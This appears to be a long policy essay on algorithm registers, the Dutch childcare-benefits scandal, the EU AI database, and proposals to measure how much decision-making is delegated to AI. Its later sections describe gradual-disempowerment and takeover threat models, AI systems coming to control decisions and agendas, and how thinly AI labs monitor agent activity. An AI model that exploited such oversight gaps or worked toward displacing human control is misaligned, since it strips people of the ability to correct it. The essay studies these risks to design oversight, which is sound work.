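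A requirement to report facts is easier to enforce. A separate New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would make employers describe the tasks they are automating and name the system's supplier. It would also give affected workers 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place on a retraining programme. Unlike the box, this would give workers something to claim, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to deny that AI was the cause. Fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations would offset that incentive only if the state could prove the denial false.

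In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on 5 November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI, and the department to publish a report on them (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025)). Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and neither chamber has passed the legislation. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

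## Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments keep a public register in which agencies describe the systems they use and what each is for. These governments are trying to avoid New York City's difficulty in spotting missing disclosures, at least for their own software.

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city algorithm registers in September 2020, and a 2024 survey counted 69 similar lists worldwide (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). Only 18% of countries require disclosure of government algorithms, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey in which 35 of 36 governments used AI but only three had a compulsory list of its uses.

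### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority's benefits office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It reclaimed families' entire childcare benefit over small paperwork mistakes, which could leave parents owing tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the office used software to score applications by risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the software did not show them why those applications had scored high. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

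The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) attributes the national Algorithm Register, which opened in 2022, partly to a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver after parliament's inquiry into the scandal. Each entry has four sections: general information, responsible use, how the system works, and metadata. One entry describes a decision tree that helps staff at the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. The entry lists the system's status as in use and its category as "impactful", and records that the inspectorate carried out a data protection assessment.

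An accurate register entry for the benefits software would have shown that a risk score determined which families staff investigated, and that citizenship affected the score. A lawyer or the data protection authority could have acted on that information years earlier. Instead, the parents' lawyers, journalists and a few MPs had to extract the facts from a reluctant tax authority.

But the benefits office would have written the entry itself, and it might have left out that citizenship was a selection criterion. The Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) says agencies may omit information about selection criteria if fraudsters could exploit it, and this system was meant to catch fraud. The entry would also have contained little about the demands for full repayment, which came from how officials and judges interpreted the benefits law. Few parents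 would have looked for the entry anyway, because they did not know that software had picked them. A register would probably have helped people who already suspected something, but done little to alert the families.

The benefits office, whose conduct prompted the register, has also been slow to use it. In June 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025) told parliament that the office had identified 46 algorithms for possible publication and published five. Customs had published all 48 of its own. The ministry blamed new software development and a shortage of staff, and postponed much of the remaining work to 2026.

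### Four registers compared

| Register | Entries | Must agencies file? | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,507 (mid-2026) | No law requires it, but central government bodies have agreed to | The data protection authority coordinates oversight of algorithms, and the ministry has asked the government's internal auditor to test the register's completeness |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 133 (mid-2026) | Yes, for central government, since February 2024 | The central government team that runs the scheme |
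| US federal inventory of AI uses | 3,611 (April 2026) | Yes, every year, for most federal agencies | The White House budget office collects the lists, and Congress's auditors have reviewed them |
| Canadian AI Register | 409 (November 2025) | Impact assessments are compulsory for automated decision systems | The Treasury Board Secretariat, which compiles the register |

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in early June 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). At that pace it would contain roughly 1,700 by December 2026.

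The British standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). Software that only summarises documents for officials would usually fall outside it. Each record has two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and a more technical description for experts (Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*).

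The American inventory is much longer partly because it includes projects that agencies are not yet using. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the inventory's 3,611 entries are systems that agencies have deployed or are piloting. The 2024 total was 1,757, so the list appears to have doubled in a year, but CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133, which would make the increase 69%.

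The number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. NASA went from about 18 entries to 425 in one year, which accounts for more than a fifth of the overall increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected better reporting, new uses and NASA's additional entries.

Since 2019, Canadian federal agencies have had to complete an impact assessment questionnaire before using an automated decision system. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a final decision by a person. A public register followed in November 2025. Each entry gives the system's purpose, main users, data sources, developer and results so far, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). Officials assembled the first version from material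 the government already had, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions (Government of Canada). It therefore made systems easier to find but was unlikely to reveal many that nobody had asked about. A second version is due by the end of 2026.

### What independent counts found missing

In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, reported that government bodies had rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk. It noted that these bodies had an incentive to rate systems lower, because high-risk systems must meet the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act.

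Dutch senators later cited the court's report as showing that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the register (Eerste Kamer). The figure more likely refers to all the AI systems the auditors counted, since 5% of the 30 high-risk systems would be one and a half systems. It is also out of date, because the register had 675 entries at the start of 2025 and has more than doubled since.

The register has larger gaps in its coverage of local government. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht had 45. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. A city with no entries might have no relevant software, or might not yet have listed what it uses.

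The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no UK central government department had registered an AI system since registration became compulsory nine months earlier. Most of the 133 records have appeared since then. This followed a government promise to publish a record for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March 2025, though the promise did not cover tools they had missed.

Das and Guha offer another check. They compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue of government technology projects, and looked for systems that appeared in both:

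| Country | Entries in the national register | Entries in the European catalogue | Confirmed in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |

Only 6 of the 135 British projects in the catalogue had a confirmed match in the British register. This doesn't prove that the other 129 are missing, because the catalogue includes many pilots and local projects outside the register's scope, and the same system can appear under different names. Norway's much higher match rate suggests that the method can find matches where they exist, but comparing the catalogue with the register gives better evidence that they cover different things than of how much either omits.

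American agencies must report, but they have discretion over what they include. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Department of Justice says its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information under sharing restrictions, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. In December 2023 GAO, the audit office of Congress, told fifteen agencies to update their inventories with required information. Das and Guha found that the average field in the latest inventory was still filled in for only 55% of entries, the lowest share of any register they compared.

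Mandatory disclosures can still be hard to find. Australia has required agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little useful information (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)).

### What registers have changed

The best-documented effects are inside government. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025), a study of the Dutch register, concluded that it was "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. Oversight bodies and campaign groups said the entries were of little use to them. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. But filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing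 its risks.

Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the Dutch competition regulator, similarly told NL Digital Government that registering systems had forced the organisation to decide what counted as an algorithm and had given it a clearer view of those it used. A government website promoting the register is likely to feature a satisfied agency, but the effect is plausible. American factories responded in much the same way when the Toxics Release Inventory first required them to add up their emissions.

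Parliament has also used the register, mostly to press agencies about what was missing from it. Dutch MPs passed a motion asking every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms, and the finance ministry's figures on the benefits office come from its reply. MPs also asked whether registration should be a legal duty. An older government web page promised a legal obligation (Dutch Algorithm Register's *About the Algorithm Register*), but in September 2025 the responsible minister said the time was not yet right. The government has instead agreed that central agencies will register their risk-selection tools, the kind of software used on the parents, by the end of 2026.

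Lawsuits have stopped some government systems, but the best-known cases did not begin with a register. In February 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, a system that combined personal data to detect welfare fraud, after campaign groups and a trade union sued. That August the British Home Office dropped software that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after a migrants' rights group challenged it in court. Neither country had a national register at the time, and the challengers first had to find out what the software did. A good register entry could have saved them some of that work.

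Defenders of registers can therefore argue that critics focus on the wrong users. Few citizens will open a register, just as few borrowers read American lending data, but researchers, auditors and advisers can use one on their behalf. Brookings used the American inventory to calculate that 54% of the Justice Department's listed uses, and 36% of the Department of Homeland Security's, support law enforcement. In its Dutch training material, *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, Waag tells advice workers to look up the algorithm that affected a client.

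This defence depends on the quality of the entries. Das and Guha found that nearly all registers have fields for a system's name, the responsible organisation and a description. Only the Dutch and American registers have fields for risks, and only the American one has a field for how to appeal, which agencies mostly leave blank. From most entries, an adviser could learn that the software exists but not how to challenge its result.

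Das and colleagues make a related criticism of the Canadian register. Of its 409 systems, 86% are for internal use, and the entries concentrate on what the technology can do. They give little detail about how much discretion staff have, what training they receive or what they do when the system's output is uncertain. These factors determine how much of a decision the software makes. An entry could accurately describe a tool that "supports" officers who assess applications, whether they overrule it every day or never.

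Registers can also mislead through selective coverage. Peljto and colleagues cite criticism that the original Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered uncontroversial uses and left out welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. A register that lists only parking software and chatbots could reassure the public about systems it omits. A survey of European registers recommends making filing compulsory and requiring agencies to explain each blank field, which would at least let readers distinguish a refusal from an oversight.

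People affected by a decision would still need to know that there was something to look up. One suggestion in Computer Weekly is to put a logo, linked to an explanation, on any government web page that uses an algorithm. Dutch MPs have asked the government to go further and tell people in the decision letter when automated risk selection played a part. That would resemble the individual notices under the GDPR, and it would reach the people affected when they could object. In July 2026 the government said it was waiting for the results of a policy study before deciding.

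### The EU database

The EU's AI Act will create an EU-wide register of systems it classes as high-risk because of their purpose, such as software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Suppliers will have to register each system before they sell it, and public bodies will have to register their use of it. Software for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that the public cannot see, although mistaken decisions in these areas can do great harm.

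In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the start of the obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

The amendments nearly removed a more important safeguard, the original act's requirement that suppliers register systems they have decided are not high-risk after all. A supplier can decide this if, for instance, its system only prepares material for a person who then makes the decision. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement, and the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, as Taylor Wessing reports. The requirement survived, although suppliers now have to provide less information (Lewis Silkin (2026)).

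A supplier that exempts itself from the EU rules will have to put its name and system on a list, and a regulator can then pick entries from the list and test whether the exemptions were justified. New York City's hiring law has no equivalent requirement.

Systems that do not count as AI will remain outside the database. Peljto and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods for producing scores, as examples of software that is not AI. If a benefits office replaced a self-learning model with a fixed formula that picks out much the same families, it would no longer have to register the system. The Dutch register covers algorithms of any kind, so it could still include the formula.

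## Proposals to disclose how much decision-making is delegated to AI

A register entry can show that a benefits office uses a scoring tool, but it rarely shows how many of the office's decisions the tool settles. Some researchers and AI companies now want organisations to publish such figures as a measure of delegation to AI, which means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, decisions that a person used to make.

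### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for such figures in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

In their account, these systems serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy goods, a protection that is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%. A government that ruins its taxpayers loses revenue, even if it doesn't care about their votes.

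AI that does the work more cheaply would weaken both protections. A strike costs an employer little if software can replace the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms and governments that keep people in charge may fall behind rivals that don't, so handing decisions to AI can make sense for each of them. The losses reinforce one another, because companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

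Economic growth could hide the change, since people might stay rich while their share of influence shrank. They could also keep their formal powers. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes hypothetical company boards that can overrule their AI advisers but see the share price plummet whenever they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes formal authority, which can persist, from effective influence, which can disappear.

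The argument is a forecast about incentives, and critics dispute several of its steps. 80,000 Hours notes that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that people could lose some influence without catastrophe. Better figures on whether people are handing decisions to AI, and how fast, would help settle part of this dispute.

### What the figures could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is still made by people. Their political metrics include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand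 it.

Unsupervised spending is probably the easiest of these to count, because companies keep payment records. If a retailer buys €300 million of goods a year and its AI purchasing system makes 40,000 of the payments, averaging €900, without anyone's approval, its unsupervised spending is €36 million, or 12% of the total. But a manager could cut the published figure to zero by approving each day's payments with one click, without looking at any of them. "Major corporate decisions" are harder to count, since no accounting standard defines one.

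*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. At least two of them would suit other businesses. One is a survey of how AI was involved, repeated each time a company makes a high-stakes decision. The other is a permission list, which sets out the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one needs. The list is more reliable than a manager's recollection because an inspector could compare it with the system's logs.

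### Who can form a majority

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, offers a more exact approach that draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

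Take a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. The table counts those ten trios before and after an AI system replaces one more human:

| Members of the deciding trio | Three humans, two AIs | Two humans, three AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three humans | 1 | 0 |
| Two humans and one AI | 6 | 3 |
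| One human and two AIs | 3 | 6 |
| Three AIs | 0 | 1 |

In the first committee, the humans can win a vote without the AIs, but the AIs cannot win without a human. If an AI replaces one more human, the AIs can win alone and the humans need an AI's vote. The number of three-member groups that can decide a vote stays the same, so only their makeup reveals the change. A published figure for the human share of seats would fall from 60% to 40%, but it would not mark this as the point at which people lost their majority.

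Counting coalitions can also understate the AIs' influence, because it ignores how members tend to vote. Suppose the two AIs in the first committee run on the same model and always agree. They then need only one of the three humans. If each human independently agrees with them half the time, the AIs win unless all three humans disagree, so they get their way in

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or 87.5% of votes.

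Each human is on the winning side only 62.5% of the time, although humans hold a majority of the seats.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose influence. Organisations can remove people from a decision, give AI systems a vote, as in the example, or let AI choose which options people see. A count of who votes would miss the last one, which they call agenda control. For example, five human councillors might choose between three bids for a contract after software had discarded 57 others. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible", because people never learn what the AI left out.

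The model's end point is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it measures how concentrated power is, and one still needs to know who is in the coalition. Boudreaux suggests that people might not recover from such a state because the AIs would have to agree to give up control, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. RAND therefore recommends minimum numbers of human decision-makers in areas such as democratic government and military operations, and checks on whether an organisation could go back to human decisions if it had to.

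### One lender, three delegation figures

Most business decisions don't involve a vote, so a company would usually have to count decisions rather than votes, and the result would depend heavily on what it counts.

Suppose a lender handles 10,000 loan applications a month, worth €100 million. Its software decides 2,000 small applications, worth €2 million, without human review. For another 7,000, worth €35 million, the software makes a recommendation that a loan officer must sign off on. Last month, officers overruled 35 of these recommendations, or 0.5%. For the remaining 1,000, worth €63 million, a manager chooses one of three loan offers that an AI selected from 40 possible versions.

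| What counts as delegated to AI | Share of applications | Share of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that nobody reviews | 20% | 2% |
| Those, plus approvals that officers almost never refuse | 90% | 37% |
| Those, plus choices among options an AI selected | 100% | 100% |

All six percentages are accurate, so a lender could publish 2% to reassure its regulator or 90% to impress investors.

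As with the Polish job centres, the low overrule rate doesn't show whether the officers are deciding anything. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests testing reviewers by sending them cases they ought to flag. If the lender put 100 plainly wrong recommendations into the queue and the officers caught 85, that would be evidence that they were really reviewing applications, but if they caught five, the 7,000 applications should be counted as unreviewed. One reply to the post points out that such tests are limited because people may notice a problem and still do nothing, either because they fear liability or because their organisation reacts slowly.

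A similar test could measure agenda control. In a random sample of cases, the lender could show managers all 40 versions of the loan and count how often they picked one other than the three the AI selected. If they rarely did, the AI's selection would be saving them time without changing their choices much.

### What AI developers publish about their own work

AI companies have published more delegation figures than most companies, largely because they use AI to build the next generation of AI. The simplest figure is the share of code written by AI. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts the share at 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These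 figures are weak evidence of who made the decisions, because an engineer may check every line of the code or none of it.

Anthropic went further in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It rates AI involvement on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (none) to 5 (fully autonomous). In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

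IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured its reliance on Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic's own AI therefore rated how much the company relies on it. The figure could still be accurate, but people outside Anthropic can't reproduce it.

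According to the same report, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in real time in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week, of which staff read roughly 50, or one in 2,000. Readers can learn more about human control from this ratio than from the 26%, because it shows how little of the agents' activity people look at.

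OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The ratio measures time, not results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a day. People still seem to matter a good deal. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents produced.

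METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, inspected Anthropic's internal evidence. Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

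When disclosure is voluntary, companies can also choose what to disclose. Firms that publish automation data disclose none of the key information about their environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The largest of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state. Developers must generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours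 to report an incident.

Neither law limits how much of its code, research or decision-making a developer can delegate to AI, or requires it to publish the amount. Anthropic's 26% could rise to 90% without the company having to publish the new figure. Both laws apply only to AI developers, so a bank or insurer that uses AI to run its business has no duties under them. OpenAI says it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, which would go beyond either law.

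### When heavy use of AI gives people more power

Some of the people who worry most about disempowerment doubt that AI use is a good measure of it. Boudreaux says his own agency has in many ways grown, because he can now build apps and simulations he could not have made before. The forum post makes a similar point about programmers, who may let AI write all their code without losing control of what they build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that depending on AI does not necessarily mean losing influence.

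Usage can also rise and fall for unrelated reasons. Anthropic divides conversations with Claude into augmentation, where a person works through a task with the AI, and automation, where the person hands the task over. In an earlier report, automation had overtaken augmentation on its chat service, but by November 2025 augmentation was ahead again. Users probably did not lose power and then regain it within months.

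Supporters of disclosure can answer this by publishing measures of control alongside measures of use. For the lender, these would be the overrule rate, the time officers spend on each case and the share of planted errors they catch. Nobody has yet shown which combination of measures separates helpful use from harmful use, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question. Until then, a high percentage of AI use is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that people have lost anything.

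### Redefinition, trust, secrecy and cost

Companies will want to choose what counts as a decision, as New York City's employers do when they judge whether the hiring law covers them. A law could limit this choice by listing the decisions that count, such as refusing a loan, dismissing a worker or making a payment above a set sum. It could also require separate totals for the lender's three categories. Companies might reduce payments to just below the set sum, but a regulator with access to the payment records could spot that.

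Honest companies can also lose trust by disclosing their use of AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, analysts and investment funds, among others. Those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology. Being exposed by a third party reduced trust more than disclosing the use of AI oneself.

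This rewards silence unless exposure is likely. Suppose disclosing costs a company 10 points on some scale of trust and being found out costs 15. Staying silent is then the better bet as long as the chance of exposure is below

10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67%.

Inspections raise the chance of being caught, and fines raise the cost. A rule that covered every competitor would also stop silent firms from taking customers from honest ones. Customers might penalize disclosure less as it became routine, but if they came to see delegation as normal, they would also put less pressure on companies to limit it.

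AI developers have a stronger case for secrecy than most other firms, because a detailed account of which research tasks AI can do might help a rival automate them too. Chan and colleagues accept this and suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, possibly publishing only industry totals. The lender's case is weaker, because its competitors would learn little from its overrule rate.

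Cost varies widely between measures. Chan and colleagues rate permission lists and surveys about high-stakes decisions as among the easiest to start with, and reviews of which AI-produced work turned out to be faulty as among the hardest. Bodkin and colleagues have costed a more ambitious idea, the comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research, and the staff responsible must explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. A pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time, excluding setup. If one project in ten would fail, 22 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure:

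1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

This is a small expense for a leading AI company. It would be a larger burden for the lender, but sampling keeps the cost from growing with every extra loan.

### Who could act on the figures

The Ugandan clinic trials suggested that information does little for people who lack the power to act on it. Disclosing how much decision-making is delegated to AI poses a further problem, because the leverage of some people who would use the figures depends on human work that AI may replace.

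Investors are an exception. Partnership on AI's *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI*, published by a non-profit whose members include technology companies, argues that they need better information to judge how companies use AI. Shareholders keep their votes and their right to sell whoever does the work. The table sets out each proposal's main users and what would become of their leverage:

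| Proposal | User | Leverage | Would it survive the replacement of human labour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National measures, such as AI's share of GDP (Kulveit and colleagues) | Voters and legislators | Elections, taxes and regulation | In law, yes, but governments would depend less on citizens' work and taxes |
| Minimum numbers of human decision-makers (Moon and Boudreaux) | Regulators and public bodies | Refusing to approve or buy a system | Yes, if officials keep that power and the skills to use it |
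| Company reports on AI use (Partnership on AI) | Investors | Selling shares and voting at meetings | Mostly, because it rests on ownership |
| Confidential reports on AI research (Chan and colleagues) | Governments | Regulation | Yes, if governments still act for citizens |
| Developers' published figures (Anthropic and OpenAI) | The public, journalists and the companies' staff | Publicity, votes, and staff's power to resign | Staff would lose most of theirs |
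| Comprehension audits (Bodkin and colleagues) | Independent auditors | Stopping a project, if a law or contract lets them | Yes, while enough people can still understand the work |

Investors may keep their leverage but use it to demand more delegation. If replacing loan officers raises profits, the lender's share price will probably rise when it discloses the change. Ownership may not protect people's influence for ever. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

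Staff at AI companies have the opposite problem. They understand the figures better than anyone and are hard to replace for now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. But their threat to leave gives them leverage only while the companies need them. As AI leads a larger share of research, the figure becomes more alarming and these employees have less power to act on it.

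The public bodies in the table depend less directly on anyone's labour, because their powers come from law. But citizens would still have to make sure that those bodies used their powers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens' ability to do this to weaken. This is a reason to pass a mandate early, while voters, workers and taxpayers can still press for one, and to give regulators duties that don't depend on a new campaign each time a figure gets worse.

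### Designing a mandate

Any mandate needs a threshold, but the usual one, the number of employees, works poorly for disclosing decisions delegated to AI. If a rule covered companies with at least 50 employees, a company that replaced 200 of its 240 workers with AI would become exempt just as its disclosures became useful. Companies have held back growth to stay below audit thresholds, and an employee threshold here would reward them for replacing workers with AI, the change the law was meant to reveal. A threshold based on revenue, or on the number of people a company makes decisions about, would avoid this.

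A threshold based on the type of AI has a weakness too, because a disclosure rule that covered only the most powerful models could push work towards the models it left out. Something similar happened after OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models for security reasons in August 2026. The computing power it gave them for one kind of training fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased use of other models for that training offset about 85% of the fall.

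A second kind of threshold would set the level at which a figure requires action, as the 5% gap does in the EU's pay directive. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a level of automation at which it would limit its own research. For the lender, action could be required when officers miss more than a fifth of planted errors. The lender would then have more reason to make the planted errors easy to spot, so someone else would have to write them.

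The units of disclosure matter as much as the thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the breakdown of AI research into standard tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). But Anthropic reports the share of tasks at each level of automation and OpenAI classifies the text its agents produce, so readers can't tell which company delegates more. Productivity estimates are even less comparable. Anthropic calculated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough, and questions what Anthropic's figure means. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff, reword the questions and offer more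 detailed answers.

A mandate would do better to ask for counts than for a single overall percentage, which is the easiest number to manipulate and misread. The lender's return could fit on one page, with the number and value of loans in each of the three categories, the overrule rate and the result of the planted-error test.

Someone would have to check the return. Logs can confirm that an officer clicked "approve", and planted errors can show whether the officer reviewed the decision first. Checking AI research is harder, because the auditors need rare expertise and only a handful of companies can hire them. Bodkin and colleagues warn that auditors who rely on those companies' voluntary cooperation may hesitate to report failures. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's, but a law requiring such access would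 make it harder for a company to withdraw it after a bad report. The law could also give every auditor the right METR negotiated, to say when a company has removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on that evidence.

Different recipients need different amounts of detail. A regulator can see the lender's records in confidence, and the public can see the one-page return. Publishing only industry totals would protect secrets but, as with New York's bill on AI and jobs, remove most of the public pressure on each company. The Platform Work Directive handles a similar problem by giving workers a short notice and their representatives the full details. A refused applicant would learn little from any of these. She needs to know whether software refused her, an officer signed off the refusal or a manager chose from an AI's shortlist, which the decision letter would have to state.
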